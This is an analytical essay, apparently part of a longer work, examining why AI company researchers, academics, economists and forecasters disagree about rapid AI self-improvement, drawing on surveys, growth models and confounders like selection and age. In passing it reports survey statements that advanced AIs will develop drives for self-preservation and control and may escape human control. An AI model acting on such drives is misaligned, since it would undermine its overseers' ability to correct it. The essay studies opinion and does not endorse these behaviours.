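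Participants offered several explanations for the divide. Company researchers said that colleagues discussed self-improvement regularly and that their leaders encouraged it. One former company researcher thought that people at the companies had seen earlier objections turn out to be false. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that anybody who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Others pointed out that companies have to impress investors, and that believers tend to leave universities for the companies.

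The four who had left frontier companies had seen the work from inside but no longer had the same employer to please. If inside knowledge were the whole explanation, their views should have resembled those of current employees. Their views were mixed, which counts slightly against that explanation, but people who lose faith in a company's plans may also be more likely to leave it.

Nationality may complicate the comparison. A professor in China told Field and colleagues that people there do not think an intelligence explosion is possible, and that Chinese AI companies care more about applications and making money. This does not necessarily conflict with the early HLMI timelines given by Grace and colleagues' respondents who had studied in Asia, since someone may expect HLMI soon and still doubt that it will improve explosively. "Asia" also includes many countries besides China, and one professor's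 impression is weak evidence about any of them.

Some prominent academics take the possibility of rapid AI self-improvement seriously. GovAI's September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion has 22 authors, more than half of them with university posts. Its authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, alongside Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. People who agree to write such a paper together are bound to share some concerns, so the list isn't evidence of what the average professor thinks. But it does rule out a simple divide between academic sceptics and believers in industry.

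The interviews are also more than a year old. An academic who saw major obstacles to automating research in 2025 might see fewer now, and the gap between the groups could have changed.

### Whether the direction has reversed since 2014

On Tomasik's graph, most people with long careers in software expected a soft, or gradual, takeoff. In the 2025 interviews, the people building the most capable AI systems were the most willing to believe that AI would automate its own development. Builders seem to have moved from doubting rapid self-improvement to believing in it.

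But the two comparisons involve different people. Tomasik's builders were mainly programmers and entrepreneurs in commercial software, and few of them worked at what would now count as a frontier AI company. His believers included a philosopher, a physicist and an independent AI theorist. The academics whom Field and colleagues interviewed were mostly machine-learning researchers, many of whom build and test systems themselves. Comparing them with company scientists therefore mainly shows how views differ by employer, and reveals little about whether builders and theorists disagree.

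The outcomes also differ. Tomasik recorded views on takeoff, but the sharpest divide in 2025 was over the path to AI that can do AI research. That step comes before takeoff, and the question is closer to one about timelines. A company scientist could see a clear path to automated research and still expect a soft takeoff.

Commitment to building general AI may have gone with belief in rapid progress all along, separately from experience of ordinary software. If so, there was no reversal. In 2012, the people most inclined to expect superintelligence soon after HLMI were those at the AGI conferences, most of whom did technical work and all of whom had chosen to spend time on general AI. In 2025, people working directly towards general AI were again the readiest to expect rapid progress, although by then many worked at some of the world's best-funded companies instead of meeting at small conferences.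 Legg, for example, wrote a thesis on machine superintelligence and later became chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind.

That reading fits the three participants from elsewhere in industry, who mostly saw major obstacles although two of them were research scientists at large technology companies, but three people are too few to test it. A better test would ask AI researchers at frontier companies, AI researchers at other companies and programmers who do not work on AI the same takeoff question. If commitment to general AI is the deciding factor, only the frontier researchers' answers should differ from the rest. If building technology makes people doubtful, all three groups should be more doubtful than theorists.

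There is also no good recent measure of opinion at the other end of Tomasik's graph, among the theorists at MIRI and similar institutes. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), published by the AI safety research organisation FAR AI, contains 17 interviews with people in AI safety. The interviewer chose participants for their variety of opinion, background and seniority, and for being easy to reach. The interviewer approached several people at MIRI, but none was available. The interviews therefore leave out the group that Tomasik associated most closely with a hard takeoff, and can't show whether its members have become more or less confident since 2014.

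## How economists, AI company staff and forecasters differ

Surveys of AI researchers include few economists, so they can't show whether economists are more doubtful about AI than the people who build it. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues put the same questions to economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the American public. They asked what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030 and what will happen to the American economy. They didn't ask about takeoff, but some of the answers are closely related to it.

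### Five groups and three scenarios

The final sample had 69 economists, 27 AI company staff, 25 policy researchers at American think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited (3%) finished the survey, which took about eight hours and paid them $100 an hour. Karger and colleagues then removed 26 who did not meet their criteria. The economists who took part were younger and less experienced than those invited, and a larger share were European. The published averages give extra weight to underrepresented kinds of economist, but the other groups were too small for this correction.

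The company staff worked for leading model developers or for heavily funded AI firms, some of which mainly apply AI models. Most results combine them with the policy researchers as 52 "AI experts", so those results can't show what staff at frontier companies think.

Respondents considered three scenarios for the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
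- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days, and a robot can load the dishwasher in any American home as fast as most people.
- **Rapid:** AI outdoes every freelance programmer, compresses years of research into months or days, and can write a prize-worthy novel and negotiate the film deal.

An ability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a professional and costs no more than the professional's salary. It counts even if law or custom stops anyone from using it.

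For each scenario, the respondents estimated the probability that a future expert panel would choose it most often. They also forecast annual US GDP growth, after inflation, in each scenario. In the table, "middle half" means the range from the lower to the upper quartile.

| Group | Average chance of rapid progress (middle half) | Median growth, 2025–2029, if progress is rapid | Median growth, 2045–2049, if progress is rapid (middle half) |
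|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% (7–20%) | 3.3% | 3.5% (3.0–4.5%) |
| AI experts | 16% (5–20%) | 3.7% | 5.3% (3.1–10.0%) |
| Superforecasters | 13% (5–15%) | 3.7% | 4.0% (2.6–5.0%) |
| Public | 18% (5–25%) | 3.5% | 4.5% (3.1–7.0%) |

Economists and AI experts are only two percentage points apart on the chance of rapid progress, while the middle half of estimates within each group spans 13 to 15 points, so knowing someone's group barely helps predict their answer.

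Their growth forecasts for the late 2040s differ more. The median economist forecast growth of 3.5% a year, which would double the economy in about 20 years, and the median AI expert forecast 5.3%, which would double it in about 13. At least three-quarters of the economists gave a lower figure than the median AI expert. But the AI experts also disagreed with each other. At least a quarter of them gave a lower figure than the median economist, and the middle half of their forecasts spans nearly seven percentage points, much more than the 1.8 points between the two medians. The medians are also uncertain because there were so few respondents. The 95% confidence intervals are 3.0% to 4.0% for economists and 3.5% to 7.0% for AI experts, so the real gap could be large or very small.

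Karger and colleagues also found that 23% of economists and 36% of AI experts expected growth of at least 5% a year in 2025–2029 if progress is rapid. That 13-point gap has a margin of error of about 17 points, so it could be due to chance. No group's median forecast was close to the 30% annual growth that some writers on AI have discussed.

### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about the economy

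In 2025 Tom Cunningham argued that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues concluded the opposite after breaking down the spread, or variance, in economists' forecasts. For growth in 2025–2029, disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario accounted for 16% of the variance, and disagreement about the chance of rapid progress for 0.3%. The rest came from each economist's own uncertainty, with 79% from uncertainty about growth within a scenario and 5% from uncertainty about which scenario would happen.

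That 0.3% of the variance equals D² × Var(p), where p is an economist's probability of rapid progress and D is the extra growth that economists on average expect from it. The published figures imply that D is about one percentage point. Raising p from 7% to 20%, the economists' lower and upper quartiles, therefore adds only about 0.13 points to forecast growth. When the same economists assumed that rapid progress would happen, the quartiles of their growth forecasts were 2.9% and 4.5%, a gap of 1.6 points.

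The probability these economists assign to rapid AI has little effect on their growth forecasts because they don't expect rapid AI to change growth very much. If someone expected it to add 30 percentage points to growth, the same change in probability would add about four points to their forecast. Cunningham is wrong about this sample, but he could be right about disagreements among people who all expect enormous effects.

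The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so if two economists disagree about which of those is more likely, it counts their disagreement about AI as disagreement about the economy. That probably isn't a large part of the total disagreement, since moving from the lower to the upper quartile in the probability given to the slow scenario would change an economist's growth forecast by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

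The next table makes a similar comparison between the groups by combining each group's average scenario probabilities with its median growth forecasts for 2045–2049. Mixing averages with medians makes the results rough, but the pattern is clear.

| | Economists' scenario probabilities | AI experts' scenario probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Economists' growth forecasts** | 2.59% | 2.61% |
| **AI experts' growth forecasts** | 3.64% | 3.68% |

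Economists and AI experts expect similar AI in 2030 but disagree about how much economic growth would follow. Economists' expected growth would rise by a percentage point if they adopted the AI experts' views on growth within each of the three scenarios, but would hardly change if they instead adopted the experts' views on how likely each scenario is.

Some of the apparent disagreement about economics may be disagreement about takeoff. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, and the later growth forecast starts 14 years after that. In between, AI could improve slowly or go through a complete takeoff. Even if progress to 2030 is slow, AI experts forecast more growth than economists (2.6% compared with 2.0%), perhaps because they expect AI to improve more in the 2030s.

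The earlier forecast doesn't solve this problem because it covers growth only up to the beginning of 2030. That is almost a year before the date of the scenarios, so the economy would have had little time to respond to the most capable systems. To separate the two disagreements, a survey would have to specify AI's abilities in a given year and ask about growth in that same year.

### A second sample, with computer scientists

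In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute gave LEAP, its standing panel of experts, a shorter version of the survey. Karger and colleagues include the results for comparison, with computer scientists shown separately.

| LEAP group | People | Median chance of rapid progress | Median growth, 2045–2049, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 54 | 20% | 4.0% |
| AI experts (industry and policy) | 126 | 23% | 6.0% |
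| Computer scientists | 51 | 15% | 5.5% |
| Superforecasters | 54–55 | 15% | 3.4% |
| Public | 706 | 20% | 5.0% |

The first and third rows show no large split between economists and computer scientists over whether AI progress will be rapid. The median computer scientist gave rapid progress a slightly lower probability than the median economist did, although a five-point gap between groups of this size could be due to chance. Computer scientists did expect more growth than economists did if progress is rapid. In both samples, the two professions gave similar forecasts for AI in 2030 but differed more on growth afterwards.

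The median chance of rapid progress among economists was 10% in the main survey and 20% in LEAP. This gap is larger than the one between economists and AI experts in either sample. LEAP recruited prominent economists who study AI, while most economists in the main survey worked on growth and technology more generally. LEAP's answers also came later on average, after AI had improved further. Comparing LEAP's economists with the main survey's AI experts would suggest that economists consider rapid progress more likely than AI experts do.

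Neither sample provides much evidence about views at frontier companies. Of the 76 industry experts who completed LEAP's first three surveys, only 20 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

### Where a believer in foom would appear

The chance of rapid progress by 2030 is a forecast about timelines, so someone who expects rapid AI self-improvement in 2035 could give it a low probability. The rapid scenario includes AI that speeds up research enormously, which is a step towards an intelligence explosion, but none of the questions is about how such AI would affect AI research.

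Forecasts of economic growth are also an awkward measure of belief in rapid AI self-improvement, because some believers expect superhuman AI to greatly accelerate growth and others expect it to kill everyone. Karger and colleagues told respondents to enter −100% if they thought human economic activity would cease. One believer might therefore forecast growth of 50% a year and another −100%, and a group that includes both could have an unremarkable average.

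The survey also nudged extreme forecasters towards the middle in several ways. Each economic question came with a chart of past data, which Karger and colleagues think may have anchored people to history. Respondents also saw that an earlier panel had given rapid progress an average chance of 22%. Experts and superforecasters who forecast growth below −2% or above 30% got a message asking them to check for mistakes. They could keep their answers, and all the consistency checks together lowered the AI experts' median forecast for the late 2040s only from 5.4% to 5.3%. These nudges can't have hidden a large majority of believers, but they may have made a small minority look more moderate.

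### Whether each field trusts its own models

In 2014, soon after objecting to Bostrom, Hanson offered an explanation for such disagreements. Every field has its own abstractions, simplified models its members learn to think with. He argued that when two fields' abstractions lead to opposite conclusions, people in each tend to trust their own and find reasons to dismiss the other's. He saw his argument with Bostrom and Yudkowsky as an example, since his models came mostly from economics and theirs from computing. One reader thought he was trying to win the argument by changing the subject to sociology. Hanson answered that his account treated both sides alike.

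If economists share a model that AI experts lack, economists' forecasts should vary less than those of AI experts, and they do. The quartiles for growth in the late 2040s are 1.5 points apart for economists and 6.9 points apart for AI experts. The reasons people gave fit Hanson's account less well. Economists most often explained their modest forecasts by saying that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers had, but Karger and colleagues found broadly similar leading reasons in every group. People seem to have weighed the same considerations differently.

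Another reader told Hanson that economics has no trouble modelling foom. The assumptions are just unusual for the field, so the two sides could agree on one model and argue about the numbers to put in it. A simple growth model supports this. Let A be the level of technology and L the number of workers, who also do the research, and suppose that new ideas get harder to find as technology advances:

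growth rate of A = k × L^λ ÷ A^β

The constant k sets the overall pace, λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In a normal economy, where the number of workers grows at a steady rate n, technology growth settles at a rate of λn/β. If λ equals β, 1% more workers each year leads to 1% better technology each year.

Now suppose that AI can do everything workers do, and that people spend a fixed share of output on more AI workers. Output is technology (A) times the number of workers (L), so better technology lets each worker pay for more new workers, and L grows at a rate proportional to A. The larger workforce then improves technology faster, which makes the workforce grow faster still. Growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it.

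The two cases use the same equation for new ideas and differ only in their assumption about where workers come from. If output also needs something AI can't supply, such as human approval or the time to run a clinical trial, growth slows to whatever pace that input allows. An economist and a computer scientist could both accept this model and still disagree completely about rapid AI self-improvement.

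Hanson's exchange with his readers also ended with an assumption. A reader sent him to a paper he hadn't known about, in which Yudkowsky set out his case in terms of microeconomics. Hanson said it confirmed that Yudkowsky thinks one project could pull far ahead mainly because the architecture of a mind matters so much. That is a disagreement about how AI works, and Hanson's view came from his years in AI research, not from economics.

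Published forecasts of AI's effect on growth also suggest that assumptions matter more than discipline. Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, finds that they range from 0.1% to 30% of extra growth a year, and traces the range to three assumptions. Economists' estimates alone span much of that range. Karger and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, and Anton Korinek's model of an economy with human-level AI, in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year.

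Hanson and his reader may both be right, since training can influence which assumptions people find natural. An economist who has studied electrification knows many examples of slow adoption, while a programmer who has watched each new model replace the last within months knows examples of fast adoption.

### Besiroglu's three reasons

Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, tried to explain the gap to economists in a talk at Stanford in October 2025. almamater.at's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future* reports that he began with a survey of leading growth economists. They expected the world economy to grow by about 2% a year over the next century, and most were 90% confident that growth would be between 1% and 4%. He contrasted them with people such as Christiano, who gave a 40% chance of a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures most of a star's energy)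 by 2040, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who predicted growth of more than 100% a year.

This contrast greatly exaggerates the gap because it compares a survey of one group with the boldest members of another. Karger and colleagues drew company staff at random from lists of firms. Their median AI expert expected 5.3% growth in the late 2040s if progress is rapid, far closer to the median economist's 3.5% than to 100%.

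Besiroglu's own case for explosive growth is an economic argument like the model above. He added that a modern data-centre chip costs about $50,000 and performs roughly as many operations per second as a human brain. If software could use the chip as efficiently as the brain uses its neurons, the chip would produce about as much value in a year as a person does. It would pay for itself within that year, so the owners could buy a second, and productive capacity would double annually.

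The calculation assumes that software as good as the brain exists, which is the hardest part. It also takes today's price as fixed, although a rush to buy chips would make them more expensive until manufacturers had built more factories. Still, an economist who accepted the software assumption would have to explain what would keep growth down to a few per cent. Besiroglu himself thinks something might. Karger and colleagues cite a review in which he and Ege Erdil give explosive growth by 2100 roughly even odds if AI can substitute broadly for human labour.

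He gave three reasons for economists' doubts, and the survey data bear on each of them.

**They extrapolate from recent history.** Growth has been steady since the Second World War, and many economists consider that the safest guide to the future, although growth has accelerated enormously over thousands of years. The survey partly supports Besiroglu, since economists' overall forecast was 2.5% for both periods, close to the recent rate. But the superforecasters, who were chosen for their accuracy, also forecast 2.5% overall, and they were the only group to give historical trends as their main reason. Economists are therefore not the only ones who reason this way.

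Economists gave rapid AI progress a 14% probability, compared with 16% from AI experts, and the economists in LEAP gave it a higher median probability than the computer scientists did. This suggests that the gap isn't explained by economists distrusting speculation about abilities that nobody has observed, since that distrust should have made their probability much lower than the AI experts'.

**Economists study what happens when existing technology gets cheaper, and neglect entirely new abilities.** An economist with this habit could accept that progress will be rapid and still underestimate its effects. This explanation fits the survey best, because economists and AI experts disagree most when both are asked to assume rapid progress. But the survey would also fit if economists had thought carefully about the new abilities and correctly concluded that other things would hold the economy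 back.

### Byrnes's criticism and the economists' replies

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made the last point more harshly in 2025, arguing that learning economics makes people worse at thinking about future AI. Economics students learn to divide the economy into labour (people) and capital (the things people use). They learn that additional workers find new things to do, so wages hold up in the long run. They also learn that when demand for a machine rises, factories make more of them and the price falls. Byrnes thinks both lessons would apply at once to an AI that could do anything a person can. There would always be more work for such AIs, and factories could always make more of them, so their numbers would keep growing instead of settling at a normal market equilibrium.

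One reader replied that the real disagreement is about whether superintelligence is plausible in the next decade or so, and that most academics, not just economists, doubt it. Byrnes agreed that computer science professors and neuroscientists make serious mistakes about AI too. But he didn't think the ten-year timeframe mattered. People plan for the climate of 2100, he said, so anyone who truly expected superintelligence within 50 years would let it shape their whole view of the future.

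The survey supports Byrnes on that point. Economists' overall growth forecast for the late 2040s was 2.5%, rising to only 3.5% if AI surpassed people at most tasks by 2030. Doubts about the date can't explain the second figure, because it assumes that date. Even economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability expected growth of only 4.0% in the late 2040s if it happened, compared with 3.3% among the more doubtful economists and 5.3% among AI experts. For 2025–2029, they expected slightly less growth than the more doubtful economists did, at 3.3% compared with 3.5%.

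An economist who agreed with Byrnes wrote that his colleagues were worse than random people at grasping what AI could do. The public did forecast higher growth than economists for the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid (4.5% compared with 3.5%), but a higher forecast isn't necessarily a better one. Superforecasters predicted 4.0%, which was closer to the economists' figure than to the AI experts'.

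Economists mainly respond that bottlenecks take time to clear. In an interview with Stanford Engineering, the economist Susan Athey said that electricity and personal computers had profound local effects long before they changed GDP growth much. Removing one bottleneck reveals others, and companies may have to reorganise production, or whole industries, to make full use of a new technology.

Some of the prominent economists polled by the Kent Clark Center gave similar reasons. The centre asked whether using AI over the next ten years would substantially raise growth in income per person in the United States and Western Europe over the following two decades. Barry Eichengreen took those two decades to be 2033 to 2053, which implies the poll was taken in 2023. Kenneth Judd expected slow adoption because people dislike change and loss of status, and Steven Kaplan pointed to regulation. Richard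 Thaler asked why AI should do what the internet and smartphones had not. Eric Maskin thought AI would probably raise growth very substantially eventually, but perhaps not within ten years.

These comments are about income, and the centre didn't ask about takeoff. Christopher Udry came closest to discussing it when he joked that AI might "take over the world". According to Karger and colleagues, the centre's polling shows that most economists agree AI will raise productivity but are unsure by how much.

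Bottlenecks like these can hold back GDP without holding back AI itself, as Davidson recognised when he decided against measuring takeoff by growth. Economists who study electrification also have no special knowledge of what might slow research inside an AI company. Athey and Thaler could be right about GDP even if an AI project became vastly superhuman in a month, at least until that AI began to affect the rest of the economy.

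Economists also differ among themselves in ways that Byrnes's criticism doesn't explain. Among the 23% who expected growth of at least 5% in 2025–2029 if progress is rapid, the median forecast was that 47% of adults would have or be looking for a job in 2050, compared with 58% among the other economists and about 62% today. Their economics education didn't stop them from imagining an economy in which machines do much of the work.

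If economics training lowers people's expectations of AI, economists with more training should forecast less growth. The survey weakly supports this. When Karger and colleagues gave more weight to experienced and North American economists, the median growth forecast for the late 2040s under rapid progress fell from 4.0% to 3.5%. But the reweighting changed the mix of both experience and region, and economists with long careers are also older, so the drop can't be attributed to training alone.

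## Other explanations for a link between background and belief

Age can distort comparisons in any profession. If older people tend to doubt rapid AI self-improvement, belief will appear to fall with experience even if nobody learned anything relevant at work. A link between profession and belief can also come from who joins the profession, what its members have read, whom they talk to and what they stand to gain.

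### Age and generation

When Tomasik shared his graph on LessWrong, one reader replotted it by birth year. Among the first nine people, whose birth years appeared on the first page of a Google search, the younger ones clearly expected a harder takeoff. The pattern was less striking after the reader found more birth years. The larger set deserves more weight because people whose birth years are that easy to find tend to be unusually famous.

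Age could affect belief because people become warier of dramatic forecasts as they get older, or because each generation keeps the impression of AI it formed early on. Someone who entered the field in the 1980s saw a boom end in disappointment. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for a median of five years, and most thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time there. Tomasik suggested looking at how individuals' views change. A person's views should become more doubtful over the decades if ageing is the cause, and stay roughly where they started if the difference is between generations.

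A partial correlation can show how much of a link age might explain. It measures how closely two things go together among people who are alike on a third. Suppose that in some sample, years of experience and belief in a hard takeoff have a correlation of −0.5, experience and age 0.8, and age and belief −0.55. (These figures are invented.) Among people of the same age, the correlation between experience and belief is then:

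(−0.5 − 0.8 × −0.55) ÷ √((1 − 0.8²) × (1 − 0.55²)) = −0.06 ÷ 0.50 = −0.12

Most of the apparent effect of experience disappears among people of the same age. Age keeps more of its link with belief, with a correlation of −0.29 among people with the same experience.

This result is sensitive to the correlation between age and belief, though. If that correlation were −0.4 instead of −0.55, the figure for experience would be −0.33 instead of −0.12. In a sample of sixteen people, the 95% confidence interval around −0.12 would run from about −0.60 to 0.42, so a sample like Tomasik's is too small to be conclusive.

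Poor measurement of experience also makes age look more important than it is. A birth year is exact, but Tomasik had to guess how much of each career to count. The same three correlations could arise if experience had an effect and age had none of its own. That would require the recorded years to correlate at about 0.85 with true experience, and true experience to correlate at about 0.94 with age. Adjusting for age would then remove most of a real effect of experience.

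The most informative comparison is between people born in the same year who have done different work. If age explains the link between background and belief, 50-year-old programmers and philosophers should hold similar views, and a 50-year-old who took up programming at 45 should hold views closer to those of other 50-year-olds than to those of younger beginners.

### Joining a field because of the belief

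People who expect rapid AI self-improvement have more reason to join an AI safety group or a frontier AI company than people who find the idea absurd. Suppose 10% of machine-learning graduates believe in it, and believers are five times as likely as non-believers to join a frontier AI company. The odds of belief among recruits would then be 5 to 9 instead of 1 to 9, so about 36% would be believers on their first day. A survey would show a large gap between the company and universities even if nobody had changed their mind.

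Some company researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed thought that "deep believers" moved from academia in this way, but that is only their impression.

Philosophy of religion offers a useful parallel because its specialists are much more religious than other philosophers. *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz, 2018) lists three earlier surveys in which 60 to 73% of philosophers of religion were theists, compared with 12 to 24% of other philosophers. To find out whether studying the arguments for God's existence makes people believe in God, De Cruz asked 139 philosophers of religion why they had chosen the subject and whether their beliefs had changed.

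About 44% mentioned a religious upbringing, identity or experience as a reason for specialising. At the time of the survey, her sample included 85 theists, 11 of whom had once been atheists or agnostics, and 33 atheists and agnostics, 12 of whom had once been religious believers. Although 23 of these 118 people had changed sides, the number of believers had only fallen from about 86 to 85. Selection therefore explains the high rate of belief much better than training does.

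These figures depend on people's memories, and De Cruz found her respondents through a mailing list and blogs. Her sample would also miss anyone who had lost both their faith and their interest in the subject. But the survey by Bourget and Chalmers, one of the three she lists, also suggests that training doesn't produce the belief. Among the graduate students specialising in philosophy of religion, 33 of 43 (77%) accepted theism or leaned towards it, compared with 34 of 47 faculty members (72%). If training did produce the belief, the faculty should have been clearly more religious than the students.

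AI companies may differ from philosophy departments because the main arguments about God's existence are centuries old, whereas staff at an AI company constantly see new experimental results that could change their minds. If selection is the whole explanation, new recruits should believe in foom as often as long-serving colleagues. If belief is more common among staff who have been there longer, that would suggest that the work influences belief, but the same pattern could appear if doubters leave sooner or if managers promote people who share the company's outlook.

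### Knowing the arguments

People in some professions are more likely than others to have read the case for rapid self-improvement, or the wider literature on AI risk. Field, who also led the 2025 interviews with company and university researchers, surveyed 111 AI experts to see whether those more familiar with that literature were also more concerned about AI risk. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Participants rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning. They then rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, both before and after reading a short passage.

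Many of them did not know the safety terms. Some 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name, and 58% were equally unfamiliar with scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it at least fairly well.)

The next table gives average agreement with four of the statements, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Field defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

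| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Academics and industry staff gave very similar answers. Safety researchers answered differently, but judging from the averages, there were only about seven of them and about fourteen industry staff.

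Field concludes that AI experts hold two distinct world views. In one, AI is a tool that people can control and always turn off, and warnings of catastrophe are overstated. In the other, AI is an agent that will develop drives of its own and may escape control. The evidence is that experts who agree with some statements tend to agree with certain others. These correlations show that the opinions tend to occur together, but they don't establish that experts fall into two separate groups. The correlations would look much the same if experts were spread evenly between the two views, with most of them somewhere in the middle.

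People who knew AI safety terms better tended to be more concerned about AI. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. The link is weaker for instrumental convergence. Familiarity with that term had a correlation of −0.23 with agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Even this correlation could come mostly from the safety researchers. If seven people in a sample of 86 knew the term two standard deviations better than everyone else, which is plausible for specialists, their low agreement with the statement would by itself produce a correlation of about −0.2. Familiarity might then have almost no link with opinion among ordinary academics and engineers.

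The reading passages were a more direct test, since Field assigned them at random. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor human extinction. Participants became slightly more concerned on average, but Field could not establish from the data that the passages had any effect. Only 87 people, about 22 per passage, got past the reading to the last part of the survey, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. A few minutes of reading is also a poor proxy for years spent among people who discuss the subject every day.

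Concern could also lead people to learn the terms. Grace and colleagues make a similar point about their survey. In it, people who had thought a lot about the question gave a median 9% chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it.

A survey at a Harvard event in March 2026 showed more clearly how people respond to the arguments. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report the answers 89 people gave before and after a talk by Soares, the president of MIRI, on why superhuman AI could cause human extinction. The median estimate of that risk, which again included permanent disempowerment, rose from about 50% to about 70%. Nine of the 15 people who had known a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten who called themselves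 experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well were no more worried than people who did not. This is only weak evidence against familiarity as an explanation, because the talk was based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and newcomers who choose to attend such a talk are probably more worried than most newcomers. The survey also had no comparison group, and some of the audience may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker. Still, after the talk, the people most familiar with the arguments gave lower estimates than the newcomers, so a survey taken only then would have misleadingly suggested that knowing the arguments makes people less worried.

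Kestin and Soares found no significant difference between people who had worked or studied at universities and people who had not. But neither they nor Field asked about the speed of takeoff. If familiarity explains why one profession believes in foom more than another, the gap should shrink when we compare people who are equally familiar with the arguments on both sides.

### Colleagues and forums

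Most of the people Field et al. interviewed said that their colleagues held views similar to their own. People who talk to each other every day can persuade each other to adopt or drop a belief, and new employees may take on the views common in their workplace.

This makes a survey less informative than its size suggests. If a survey covers m people from each of several employers, and a share ρ of the variation in opinion lies between employers, its n respondents are equivalent to only n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Field and colleagues counted five frontier AI companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Suppose a survey covers 20 people at each, and a fifth of the variation in opinion lies between the companies. The 100 respondents are then equivalent to about 21 independent ones. If half of them believe in foom, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points instead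 of the usual 10. Surveying 200 people at each company would hardly help, since the 1,000 respondents would be equivalent to about 25 independent ones.

With so few companies, chance can also create a link between employer and belief. If the founders of two or three companies happened to believe in rapid self-improvement and hired people who agreed with them, belief would seem to depend on profession when it actually came from the views of a few founders.

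People in different professions read the same online forums, which makes the influence of forums easier to separate from that of work. If a forum shapes its readers' views, an economist and an engineer who both read it should agree with each other more than with colleagues who don't. Most surveys don't cover what people read, and even in those that do, people may have chosen a forum, like an employer, because it suited views they already held.

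### Money and status

Staff at AI companies may benefit from high expectations of AI, which bring in investment and raise the value of their shares. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of Anthropic staff and 39% of American adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

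Self-interest doesn't explain these answers well. In both groups, the people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, so the staff were not simply forecasting good news. Experience with AI may matter more. Of the staff, 59% said that AI cut the time for a task it suits to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of American adults who use AI at work. That could be because Anthropic's staff have better tools or use them better, or because AI is especially good at programming. A comparison with programmers at ordinary companies would be more revealing than one with the general public. The questions were also about what AI will be able to do by a certain date, so they measure beliefs about timelines more than beliefs about takeoff.

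Financial interest does not clearly favour belief in rapid AI self-improvement. Investors like to hear that AI will be very powerful, but they should be less pleased to hear that one self-improving project will leave all the others behind, since that would make shares in every other AI company nearly worthless.

Academics have interests too. A scientist at a frontier company told Field and colleagues that people in universities felt they could not discuss such things without risking their funding. Specialists can also protect their standing by attributing outsiders' fears to ignorance. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 55% of the AI researchers who answered the question thought people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Researchers might answer this way to protect their status, or because the public really does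 misunderstand AI research.

If company staff exaggerate to please investors, they should sound more cautious when they speak anonymously. Field and colleagues promised their interviewees anonymity, and the company researchers still saw a clearer path to automated AI research than the academics did. This is evidence against deliberate exaggeration, but it doesn't rule out wishful thinking, since people can sincerely believe things that benefit them financially. If wishful thinking explains the difference, staff with valuable shares should be more confident than colleagues who do the same work and own none.

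Comparing people at AI companies with people at universities may also understate the effect of money, because some academics are affiliated with both. GovAI's 2026 paper on intelligence explosions lists the economist Anton Korinek under both the University of Virginia and Anthropic. A survey that recorded only his university post would count him as having no stake in an AI company.

### Where and when people answer

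Many frontier AI researchers work in or near Silicon Valley, so differences in belief between company and university researchers may partly be due to location. Several of Field and colleagues' participants with European perspectives, particularly from Germany and the United Kingdom, described scepticism about an intelligence explosion. One PhD student contrasted it with "Silicon Valley's completely different mindset". Google DeepMind could provide a natural test because its headquarters are in London. If region matters more than employer, its London researchers' views should be closer to those of British academics than to those of their colleagues in California.

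Where people studied can distort a comparison between professions even when they all work in the same country. If 60% of the engineers in a sample and 20% of the economists had studied in Asia, the 11-year gap that Grace and colleagues found in forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would by itself make the engineers' average forecast more than four years earlier than the economists'.

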